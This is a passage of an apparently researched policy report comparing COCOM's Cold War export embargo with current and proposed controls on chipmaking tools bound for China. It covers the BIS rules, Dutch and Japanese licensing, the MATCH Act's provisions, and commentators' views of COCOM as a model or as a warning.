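# COCOM's Embargo on the Soviet Bloc as a Precedent for Chipmaking-Tool Controls on China

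## Background: COCOM and chipmaking tools

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) was an informal committee in Paris through which the United States and its allies agreed, from 1950 to 1994, which goods to keep out of the Soviet bloc. Officials and analysts are arguing over it again in December 2026 because Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, which would ban sales of key chipmaking machines to every buyer in China and press the allies that build such machines to adopt the same ban. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last senator whose approval the bill needed has agreed to put it into the annual defense package. Some supporters also want a standing body, and Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) calls for a "CoCom 2.0". Several European governments object to the bill, and Xinhua's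 *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic: "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

### Founding, members and status

American officials began to argue in 1947 that trade with the Soviet Union could strengthen its military. By 1949, Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb had led Britain and France to a similar view. According to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress, Britain and France then led the talks with other Western European governments. American officials preferred this because they thought the talks were more likely to succeed if Europeans led them. A standing committee appealed to the Europeans largely because it could assure a government that turned down a sale that a neighboring country's firm would not quietly take the order.

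COCOM began work on January 1, 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research office of the US Congress, lists seven initial members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. By 1989 the seventeen members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out as neutrals. Since both could supply some of the listed goods, they cooperated informally and, in OTA's judgment, somewhat unpredictably.

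COCOM was not based on a treaty. It was a "gentlemen's agreement", which Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, defines as a political or moral commitment that creates no legal duty but that each party expects the others to keep. OTA doubted that a written text had ever existed. Secrecy helped hold the arrangement together, because some governments would have faced opposition at home to an open embargo, and because Moscow had less to retaliate against when a government admitted nothing. The US government disclosed the committee's existence only in 1953. Kempe and Lachica (1984), in *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, found that its headquarters at 58 rue La Boétie still had no plaque and no entry in the Paris phone directory. West German officials told OTA that COCOM would probably collapse if it became a formal organization, since the French in particular would not acknowledge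 it in public.

Ministers were supposed to set COCOM's policy in a separate Consultative Group, but it soon stopped meeting, and mid-level diplomats and technical specialists ran the system in continuous session. Wrubel, drawing on the former Pentagon official Richard Perle, puts the permanent secretariat at about a dozen people and the budget, which the members shared, at roughly $500,000 a year. Until 1976 COCOM had no computer and no simultaneous translation. Perle gave these details while complaining about COCOM's weakness, but nothing in the other accounts suggests a larger operation.

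### The three lists

COCOM's members kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Nearly all their disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods, or items with both civilian and military uses. OTA's examples are jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

COCOM's members applied the common list through export licenses, the government permits a firm needed before shipping a controlled item abroad. Each member wrote the list into its own regulations, and its own licensing office, not COCOM, granted or refused licenses.

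The industrial list had three levels. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I to the Communist bloc unless COCOM granted an exception. Goods on List II could be sold to the bloc up to a fixed quantity or value, and larger sales needed an exception. Firms were free to sell goods on List III, but the exporting government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to the committee. List I had ten groups, including metalworking machinery, electronic and precision instruments, and rubber products.

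Members reviewed the lists every few years, and every change needed unanimous consent. For the review that began around 1979, governments had to submit proposals at least four months ahead and could file counterproposals after that. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and an agreed list took effect after 60 days. Because of the unanimity rule, any one government could keep a new item off the list, or keep an old item on it after the others had lost interest.

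COCOM never published its lists, but readers could work out most of their contents by taking the American control list and removing the items it marked as controlled by the United States alone.

### How a request for an exception reached Paris

A firm that wanted to sell a List I item could seek permission for that single sale. In 1970 and 1971, for example, the British manufacturer International Computers Limited wanted to supply two of its 1906A computers, worth more than £5 million, to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow.

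The firm could not apply to the committee in Paris itself and had to persuade its own government to submit the request. Governments argued early on about how small a sale had to be to be exempt from committee review. In minutes that the CIA has released, the British delegate proposed that exporting governments submit every List I shipment above a small value to the committee before authorizing it.

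Delegates met weekly to consider requests. Each government reviewed every case, and any one of them could block a sale by objecting. In Washington in the late 1970s, according to OTA, the State Department's Office of East-West Trade received each request and passed it to a working group from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If the group could not agree, the case went to deputy assistant secretaries and finally to assistant secretaries. At each stage, reviewers considered the technical specifications, the proposed user and use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing from a country outside COCOM. So although the embargo covered whole countries, officials still had to judge individual buyers.

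COCOM's procedure allowed 18 days for a decision, then an automatic two-week extension, then further weeks if the requesting government agreed. The United States broke these limits more than any other member. The General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American export officials did not know the deadlines existed. European firms suspected that Washington was stalling their sales to help American competitors.

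The United States objected to the sale of the British computers. In October 1970 a Foreign Office minister told members that Britain was talking to its allies about easing computer sales "subject to the provision of adequate safeguards as to their use", according to Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament. The formal route for a sale ran from the firm to the government to the committee, but a conversation between Prime Minister Edward Heath and President Nixon settled this one. Heath raised the Serpukhov sale in December, and Nixon agreed to have it re-examined. By March 1971 members of Parliament were asking whether Nixon wanted rights of on-site inspection, and in July Heath told the House of Commons that the United States had withdrawn its objection and that the contract would carry conditions (Hansard, 1971).

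From 1974 to 1977 the committee considered 5,322 requests for exceptions and turned down 101, or about 2%. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals of 1977. It also made 419 of that year's 1,087 requests, largely because American firms led the world in computers, which were among the goods that most often needed an exception. The low refusal rate is weaker evidence of the committee's leniency than it seems. OTA reports that governments commonly kept awkward cases from the committee, either because they decided that no request was necessary or because they preferred to deal with one another at senior levels.

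### Enforcement by each member

COCOM had no inspectors and no penalties. If a firm shipped a listed machine without permission, only its own government could punish it, under national law, and some members looked harder for violations than others. A government could also defy a COCOM refusal by declaring a "national interest exception", though a State Department official told OTA that members had done so only about twelve times in thirty years.

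The United States controlled re-exports of its products itself, in addition to its partners' licensing. A French company that had bought a controlled American product needed a new American license to resell it, just as an American exporter would. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the United States was the only one of the seventeen members to do this.

### Chips and the machines that make them

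By the 1970s, American officials worried more about the Soviet Union acquiring the means to make goods than about it buying the goods themselves. In 1976, a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended that controls focus on design and manufacturing know-how. It also singled out "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing, a category that closely fits chipmaking tools.

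A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin disks of silicon called wafers, one layer at a time. Deposition machines coat the wafer with a film a few atoms to a few hundred atoms thick. Lithography machines then project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching machines remove the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection and measurement tools check each stage for defects and misalignment. A fab repeats this cycle dozens of times for a single chip, so lacking any one kind of tool can stop production.

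Few companies can build these machines. Casey notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produce much of the world's supply. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make deposition and etching tools. KLA, also American, specializes in inspection. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, with Nikon of Japan as a smaller rival, and ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. A common embargo on chipmaking tools would need agreement among far fewer governments than COCOM did, at least while China cannot build equivalents.

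Engineers sort chips by process generation, labeled in nanometers (billionths of a meter). A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, although the label no longer measures any part of the chip. Advanced chips are made with the newest processes and used in phones, data centers and AI systems. Mature chips, made with processes of roughly 28 nanometers and above, are used in cars, refrigerators and factory equipment. Some American writers, including in Just Security, call these "foundational" chips.

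Lithography matters most in determining which kind of chip a fab can make, because light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) describes an EUV machine as the size of a bus, with more than 100,000 parts and a price of $250 million. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export one to China. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its best version, immersion lithography, sharpens the image by passing the light through a film of water.

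The present dispute is mainly about these DUV immersion machines because they can serve both kinds of fab. They ordinarily print mature chips, but a fab can also use multi-patterning, which divides one fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer several times, to print chips that a single exposure could not. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses such machines widely on its 7-nanometer lines. Multi-patterning is slow and wasteful. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Even so, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) projected that China's several hundred DUV machines would print millions of high-end processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside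 finished chips, during 2026.

A computer at Serpukhov raised the same difficulty, because no one could tell from the hardware what its owner would do with it. Unlike a 1970s computer, chipmaking tools need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates, many of them from the manufacturer, so a government can still put pressure on a fab years after the sale.

### The end of COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

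After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of Washington's allies came to see COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia and its neighbors into the world economy. The members agreed by 1993 to dissolve it, and it ceased operations on March 31, 1994. Two years later a larger group of countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia, India and South Africa but not China.

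Wassenaar also keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but it requires much less of its members. John Holum, a senior State Department official, told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." Under COCOM, one government could veto another's export of the most sensitive goods, and no member could license a sale that another member had refused. Wassenaar members have no veto over each other's exports. Each government makes its own licensing decisions and tells the others about certain sales. Wassenaar's founding documents also state that it is not directed against any state or group of states.

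Wassenaar kept COCOM's rule that changes to the control lists require consensus. The rule had been a nuisance among allies, but it became a serious obstacle with Russia as a member, and Just Security reports that Moscow has blocked updates since 2022. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, add that China is neither a member nor an agreed target, so the arrangement offers no ready way to organize an embargo against it. To get the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools, Washington bargained with the two governments directly. American officials acknowledged a deal in January 2023, and within about two months both countries had announced new controls, without saying that they had coordinated them with the United States.

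## Embargo by country and licensing by end use

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 joined a set of American rules that differ from COCOM's lists mainly in the facts an official needs before deciding on a license. Commentators often describe the difference as one between embargo and licensing, but this is imprecise because COCOM's members also ran their embargo through export licenses.

Under a country-wide control, the official needs to know what the item is and which country it is going to. Under an end-use control, the official also needs to know the buyer's plans, such as whether a fab will use an etching machine to make phone processors or car chips. A named-company control depends on who the buyer is, and usually on who owns it. A seller can identify a machine's type from its specification sheet before shipping it, but a fab can change what it makes a year after delivery, and a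 company can change its name or shareholders.

How strict a control is depends on a separate choice, the license policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Under a policy of denial, they always refuse. A country-wide license requirement with lenient review may stop very little, while an end-use rule with a policy of denial can cut off a fab's supply completely.

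### COCOM's lists and exceptions

COCOM was closer to the country-wide model, but it never embargoed all trade. Soviet buyers could order anything not on its lists, and even List I goods could be approved as exceptions for civil use. When an exception carried conditions on use, as the one for the Serpukhov computers did, it worked much like an end-use license.

COCOM had no counterpart to today's company blacklists. Blacklisting one Soviet factory while licensing another would have achieved little, because the same state owned both.

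### The American rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports of dual-use goods, issued the first of the current rules on October 7, 2022. For a short list of advanced deposition tools, BIS required a license for any buyer in China. For everything else under American jurisdiction, down to ordinary spare parts, the requirement depended on the fab. An exporter needed a license if it knew that the item would help make chips at a Chinese fab that produced any of the following:

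- logic chips, which process data, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometers or below;
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 or more layers.

BIS presumptively denied licenses for Chinese-owned fabs above these thresholds and promised to review applications for foreign-owned ones case by case. An American company could sell an unlisted etching machine to a 28-nanometer fab without a license but needed one to sell the same machine to a 14-nanometer fab. The American restriction on servicing began with this rule, which also barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting the advanced fabs without a license, even when a foreign firm had built the machine.

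In October 2023 BIS lengthened the country-wide tool list and sorted DUV immersion machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up each new pattern with the one beneath it. Overlay matters for multi-patterning because small misalignments between exposures add up. BIS put machines accurate to 1.5 nanometers or better in the strictest class. For machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometers, which include ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, it wrote a narrower rule that included an end-use test.

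That narrower rule applied to foreign-made machines. American export law ordinarily covers a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts and technology make up more than 25% of its value. BIS cut this threshold to zero for the older immersion machines, but only when the buyer was making advanced logic chips and the exporting country did not control the machine itself. A single American component was then enough to bring a Dutch scanner under American law if it was going to a 14-nanometer fab, while exports of the same scanner to a 28-nanometer fab were still left to the Dutch government.

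The December 2024 rule relied more on naming companies and controlling foreign-made goods. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers who need a license for American goods. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei had been on the list since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022. Tom's Hardware also notes that Commerce officials must assess each subsidiary or affiliate separately, so a newly founded one can trade until they get to it. The same rule extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made tools. BIS had revised the chip and tool controls annually for two years but had not substantively updated them since the December 2024 rule, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in 2026.

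### The foreign direct product rule

BIS controls other countries' exports mainly through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American law to a good made abroad if the good is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. BIS specifies which goods and which buyers or destinations each version of the rule covers. In 2020 it used a version aimed at Huawei to stop Taiwan's TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule applied to those chips because TSMC's fabs depended on American tools.

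The two versions that BIS added in December 2024 concern chipmaking equipment. One covers listed tools going to any buyer in China, and the other covers a wider set of items going to certain companies on the Entity List. Both reach far because modern machines contain chips, and almost every chip is made in a fab that uses some American equipment. A Dutch or Japanese tool can thus fall under American law because of the chips in its control electronics.

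BIS chose not to apply this reach to exports from some thirty countries, including the most important ones, the Netherlands and Japan. It expected these countries to run adequate controls of their own. The exemption left ASML and Tokyo Electron answerable to their own governments, and much of the MATCH Act concerns the conditions for continuing it.

### Dutch and Japanese licenses, and the servicing gap

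Since September 2023, the Dutch government has required a license to export ASML's more accurate immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upward, to any country outside the European Union. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i, taking over those licensing decisions from the US government. It added more measurement and inspection tools in April 2025. Japan's rule, in force since July 2023, covers 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching, and exempts 42 friendly destinations from its individual license requirement.

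Neither rule names China. Both are list-based and apply to every Chinese buyer, so in form they resemble COCOM's industrial list more than the American end-use rule does. Unlike COCOM's members, each government decides on licenses alone and case by case. A Dutch official can license a 1980i for a fab that makes car chips and refuse it for one that does not.

The three governments differ most on servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk, even in fabs known to make advanced chips and even when their governments would no longer let them sell the machine. For a fab that already owns its scanners, access to servicing may matter more than the sales rules.

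### What the MATCH Act would change

Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April, and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a House bill that closely followed a March draft, the U.S. House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Baumgartner then softened the text in committee with the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). He carried most of the changes into the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered in June for the annual defense package. Press accounts often confuse these versions, and many still report that allies would have 150 days, the figure in the bills as introduced.

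| | U.S. Senate bill, April | U.S. House draft, March | U.S. House text for the defense package, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | up to 90 days | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Policy on sales of key tools | denial | denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing | license, with a policy of denial | license, with a policy of denial | license |
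| Key tools that the text itself specifies | DUV immersion, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition, tools for vertical connections through chips, and all tools already under country-wide license | the same | DUV immersion, and the tools in BIS's two main equipment categories |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | the same | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | none | after five years | after five years |

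All the versions combine a country-wide control with a control on particular fabs and companies. The country-wide control applies to what the June text calls "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China and the other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at a comparable standard. COCOM's reviewers similarly considered whether a buyer could get the same machine elsewhere. The Senate bill defines these criteria most exactly. It counts a Chinese tool as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside China would be indifferent between it and the market leader's tool, or would prefer it, and it counts Chinese output as sufficient only if it could meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern. The June text leaves both judgments to officials at Commerce and State, who must repeat their review each year.

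Congress has made the judgment itself for DUV immersion machines. The March draft covered them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would remove the distinction between newer and older scanners that the 2023 rule depends on. The June text does the same by adopting a BIS lithography category but setting aside one of its technical parameters, apparently the one for overlay. An NXT:1980i would then be treated the same as an NXT:2000i.

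The proposed country-wide ban on cryogenic etch tools was removed at the committee stage. These tools etch at very low temperatures, which helps memory makers cut deep, narrow holes through many stacked layers. The main new country-wide prohibition left is on DUV lithography. Tom's Hardware reported that it was the only one, but the June text also writes into law BIS's existing equipment categories as they stood on January 1, 2026, so an administration could not loosen them alone. Officials could still designate cryogenic etch in an annual review if they found that China could not match it.

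The second part of the bill would block nearly all equipment and parts, chokepoint tools or not, from fabs that make advanced chips or belong to a listed chipmaker or a Chinese maker of chip tools. Supporters want this because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains, a company can buy a machine for an older fab and later move it to a more advanced one. Controls on the whole company make such a transfer pointless. The March draft was the broadest, covering any facility that a listed company had ever owned and even affiliates whose only tie was a joint research agreement. The June text no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, but any of their fabs that make advanced chips would still be covered.

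Every version of the MATCH Act exempts from its country-wide control any fab in China that existed when the law passed and that a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have such fabs. So although the act's supporters present it as a ban for every buyer in China, whether the ban applies depends in part on who the buyer is.

### The deadline and the fallback

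Under the June text, American officials would open talks with the supplier governments on the day the law took effect. They would have 90 days to identify the tools and fabs and 120 days to report on the talks. By day 240, they would have to certify that every allied supplier had adopted country-wide controls or measures with the same practical effect. Otherwise, they would have to send Congress a list of the countries that had not. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If the law were signed in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in August 2027, or in October with a full extension.

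For the countries on that list, Commerce would have to impose the controls itself. The bill suggests several ways to do it:

- BIS could claim jurisdiction over the foreign tools directly, through the foreign direct product rule or a zero threshold for American content.
- It could remove the exemption that it gave allied countries in 2024.
- It could restrict what foreign firms do with American components already under its jurisdiction. The light source in an ASML immersion scanner, for example, comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.
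- It could invoke General Prohibition 10, an existing rule under which nobody may sell, move or service an item that they know someone exported illegally.

BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government calls this reach unacceptable between partners.

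An ally could end the American controls on its exports by adopting equivalent ones. If it later weakened them, including by granting licenses too freely, Washington would have 60 days to restore its own. COCOM worked by veto and consent, whereas under this arrangement the United States would judge whether its allies' licensing was strict enough, and no ally could block an American license.

Eastland's December account suggests that toolmakers won one concession, on servicing. Eastland reported that the bill would have barred firms like ASML from maintaining restricted machines, and that they will now need American permission instead. How much this helps them depends on license policy, which is unclear in the June text. Its main provisions require a license for servicing but don't set a standard for reviewing applications, whereas sales face a presumption of denial. But a later clause, on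 annual reports to Congress, has officials certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause just before it sets out the presumption of denial. If the final law keeps both passages, BIS will have to choose between them. The definition of servicing is broad and includes remote diagnosis, software updates and maintenance advice.

ChinaTalk describes the bill as making controls almost immutable. That fits the Senate version, which has no expiry date. Under both House texts, the law would lapse after five years, though regulations and proceedings already under way could continue.

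### Where the bill stands

In July 2026, House Republican leaders moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defense package. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) treated this as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. The House passed its version of the package that month, according to *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), from Speaker Johnson's office. The White House opposed the three bills, Semafor reported in August, and three conservative groups wrote to House leaders to demand that the bills stay in the final legislation.

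Negotiators from the two chambers then worked on a common text, the stage at which an administration usually lobbies for changes. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Eastland's sources said the bills had come through with minimal changes. Negotiators have not yet published the final text, so the choice between 150 and 240 days, the list of named companies and the exact servicing rule remain open. Neither chamber has held its final vote, but Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act now looks more likely than not to become law.

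### One scanner under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company that isn't on any blacklist runs a fab making 28-nanometer chips for cars and orders an NXT:1980i from ASML.

Under a COCOM-style list, ASML would apply to the Dutch government for permission to sell an immersion scanner to a Chinese fab. If the members had put immersion scanners on List I, the Dutch could not approve the sale alone, because of the machine's type and destination. They could refuse it or ask the committee for an exception. Every member would then consider the scanner's specifications, the fab, the chips and whether an equivalent could be bought from a non-member, and any member could block the sale. After a refusal, there would be no machine in China to check, but members would still have to make sure that scanners sold elsewhere were not re-exported there. After an approval, the checks would depend on the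 conditions. For example, if the fab had promised to make only car chips, its production line would have to be inspected. If the members had put scanners on List II instead, the Dutch government could license them up to a quota, and the main task would be counting them.

Under today's rules, ASML again applies to the Dutch government, which has required a license for this model since 2024 and decides alone. The government must judge what the fab makes now, whether the company intends to move to finer chips, and whether the scanner might end up at another company. Washington's zero threshold for American content applies only to advanced fabs and only where the exporting country has no control of its own, and its 2024 rules exempt Dutch exports. Washington has no formal vote, but it can still try to persuade the Dutch, and American parts suppliers remain under American law.

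Monitoring a license is harder than approving it. The 1980i can print finer features through multi-patterning, so someone must check over the following years whether the line still prints 28-nanometer chips and whether the scanner is still there. The Dutch government has few ways to do this from The Hague. ASML's engineers visit the machine regularly and are probably best placed to check, but their employer wants to keep the customer.

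Until the MATCH Act's deadline, the sale would go through the Dutch system as before, so the fab would have good reason to hurry its order. After that, the licensing decision would depend almost entirely on the scanner's type and destination. If the Netherlands had adopted a matching control, the Dutch government would decide; otherwise BIS would. Under the June text, either would start from a presumption of denial, and the fact that the fab makes car chips would no longer be enough to win approval. The buyer's ownership would still matter. If Samsung had owned the fab since before the law passed, the country-wide control would not apply. Officials would then have to watch for a sale of the fab or the scanner to a Chinese company, because the bill also covers transfers inside China.

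The rule is easiest to apply when it blocks a scanner from being shipped. For DUV machines already in China, licensing decisions apply to repairs instead of sales. If the carmaker's supplier bought its 1980i in 2025, ASML would need permission to replace a worn part or update the software. Unless officials refuse every request, they will have to decide which fabs can get repairs, and to do that they need to know what each fab is making.

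## Three views of COCOM as a precedent

Supporters of a country-wide ban want to spare officials from having to work out what each Chinese fab is making. Some of them point to COCOM as proof that allies can keep up a common embargo for decades. Other writers see the same history as a warning. A third group cares more about whether the allies agreed to an embargo than about how much it covers. All three camps accept some controls on China, and each has internal disagreements.

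### COCOM as a model

Marks (2023) makes the strongest claim for the embargo. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, he thinks it only a slight exaggeration to call export controls, together with the NATO alliance, the key to the West's victory. He recalls that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a country that looked like America in the early 1950s. He credits the allies for acting together, but also thinks the Soviet bloc made their work easier by isolating itself. Stalin had kept it out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for rebuilding Europe, so the allies had little East-West trade to police.

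Unlike the Soviet bloc, China joined the world economy, so Marks considers an embargo as broad as COCOM's "impossible" today. He wants a narrower one, limited to dual-use technologies with a clear military value. Under his proposal, the United States would negotiate "a new COCOM" with its European and Asian allies, and they would decide together where to draw the line on trade and investment. He sees no use in the United States acting alone, since other countries' firms would take the sales. He also has little faith in blacklists, because a listed company can buy through an unlisted one.

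He would also add the enforcement that COCOM lacked. Congress would let American exporters sue anyone who evaded the rules and recover three times their losses, as the antitrust laws do. A toolmaker that had lost an order by obeying the rules would then have a reason to track down the rival that broke them. Marks admits that European governments may not go as far as Washington, but he sees no other way to make the controls effective.

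Galeev and Sastry are more cautious. They conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they expect less from a successor. Part of their explanation is timing. The allies had COCOM running before transistors transformed telecommunications, so the embargo reinforced a lead that America already had. Today Washington has to assemble its coalition in the middle of the race. They draw these lessons from the record:

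- The main suppliers have to act together. A former head of BIS compared controls by one country to "damming half the river".
- Governments need to know where controlled goods go after they leave the factory. COCOM often lost track of them, and Galeev and Sastry favor a registry that would record the location of advanced AI chips.
- COCOM worked under nearly ideal conditions and still leaked, so nobody should expect today's controls to be airtight.

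They add that policy discussions in China tend to focus on a different precedent, ChinCom, the stricter export controls that the allies imposed on China after it entered the Korean War. ChinCom was more a punishment than a long-term effort to hold back a technological rival.

Marks, Galeev and Sastry all cite COCOM, mainly as a model for regular cooperation among allies. Chris McGuire and the sponsors of the MATCH Act want something closer to COCOM's country-wide list, but they don't cite COCOM and their case doesn't depend on it.

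McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, put that case to a House subcommittee in November 2025. The argument of McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, comes down to four steps:

1. China cannot make advanced chips without foreign tools, and will not be able to for years. Tools account for 70–80% of the cost of building an advanced fab, and five American, Dutch and Japanese companies sell 80–85% of them. A fab that used only Chinese tools could probably manage no better than a 90-nanometer process, which dates from 2004.
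2. A rule that depends on the buyer fails because Chinese companies open subsidiaries and affiliated fabs faster than officials can list them.
3. A rule that binds only some suppliers fails because the others take the sale. Congressional investigators found that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not freely supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half.
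4. So every supplier should refuse the same tools to every buyer in China.

McGuire argues that a country-wide rule is fairly easy to apply and leaves far fewer openings for diversion inside China. His rule would be much broader than the MATCH Act's, covering every tool that can process wafers 300 millimeters across, the size that all advanced fabs use. Most fabs making chips at 90 nanometers or below also use that size, so the rule would slow China's production of mature chips too. He counts this as a benefit because he expects China to dominate that market otherwise. He would also make fabs everywhere choose between American and Chinese tools. COCOM's members never went that far, since their lists restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, not purchases from it.

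Without waiting for allies to agree, McGuire would suspend the exemption that keeps Dutch and Japanese tools outside the American rules, then restore it for any country that adopted fully equivalent controls. He cites as a precedent the coalition that Washington built against Russia in 2022, when it exempted allies that adopted matching controls.

The MATCH Act's sponsors make a shorter version of the same case in their April announcement of the bill, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). They say that Chinese front companies exploit gaps in the present rules and that allies' firms fill orders American firms must turn down. Ricketts objects partly on grounds of fairness, saying the current arrangement "puts American companies last". Senator Andy Kim, the bill's lead Democrat, wants Congress to show other governments that the controls will last.

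### COCOM as a warning

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Dartmouth political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno observe that COCOM's members belonged to military alliances aimed at the Soviet Union, traded little with it and met constantly. Even so, the control lists kept growing, controlled goods kept reaching the Soviet bloc and member governments kept quarreling. The effort against China has fewer of those advantages, so Lind and Mastanduno expect the same problems to be worse.

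Lind and Mastanduno begin with how control lists grow. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, promised a "small yard" of sensitive technologies behind a "high fence". American officials under COCOM also meant to be selective, they argue, but several pressures made that hard. One is that almost any advanced product has some military use. In Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, an interview about the article, Mastanduno gives the example of supercomputers. If the allies agree to keep supercomputers from Moscow, and Soviet engineers then get similar power by linking ordinary personal computers, officials will want to ban personal computers too. The allies will reply that anyone can buy one on a street corner. Multi-patterning on older DUV scanners poses the same problem for controls on chipmaking tools.

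Political pressure also expands the controls. Presidents use them to punish a rival for an invasion or a human rights abuse, although their allies agreed only to deny it military technology. Members of Congress accuse officials of being soft, and the officials find it safer to ban too much than too little. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno: "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." As the list of controlled items grows, licensing offices have more cases to judge and allied firms have more business to lose, so enforcement weakens even as the written rules get stricter.

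Their second argument is that China would make better use than the Soviet Union did of technology that gets through. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western equipment by theft, smuggling and legal purchase, but its planned economy was bad at absorbing it and spreading it between factories. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the embargo probably helped the West stay ahead, though they think its effect can't be cleanly separated from that of Soviet inefficiency. Chinese firms, by contrast, compete on world markets and have repeatedly adopted and improved foreign technology. An embargo that leaked as much as COCOM's would therefore hold China back less, and might even help it if scarcity pushed its engineers to find substitutes sooner.

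Lind and Mastanduno concede to the optimists that, as in the Cold War, the United States and its closest partners hold most of the advanced technology in question. But the Netherlands and Germany do not fear a Chinese attack as they once feared a Soviet one, and they have far more trade to lose. China can also retaliate, for example by withholding critical minerals, whereas Moscow could never retaliate in high technology.

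COCOM's decisions also took effect for all its members at once. Today Washington bargains with one government at a time, and Chinese buyers stock up in the months between an American announcement and an allied one. When allies lag, American officials are tempted to use extraterritorial controls. Lind and Mastanduno expect these controls to strain the alliances and give foreign firms a reason to design products without American parts.

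Even so, neither opposes export controls. In the interview, Mastanduno said the restrictions are worth the trouble if Washington keeps the list short and expects only a modest contribution to its lead. Lind added that slowing China down gives the United States time, which is valuable only if the country uses it to strengthen research, its skilled workforce and regulation at home. Their advice is nearly the opposite of McGuire's. They think each tool added to the list makes it harder to keep the allies who have to enforce it.

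### Consent before coverage

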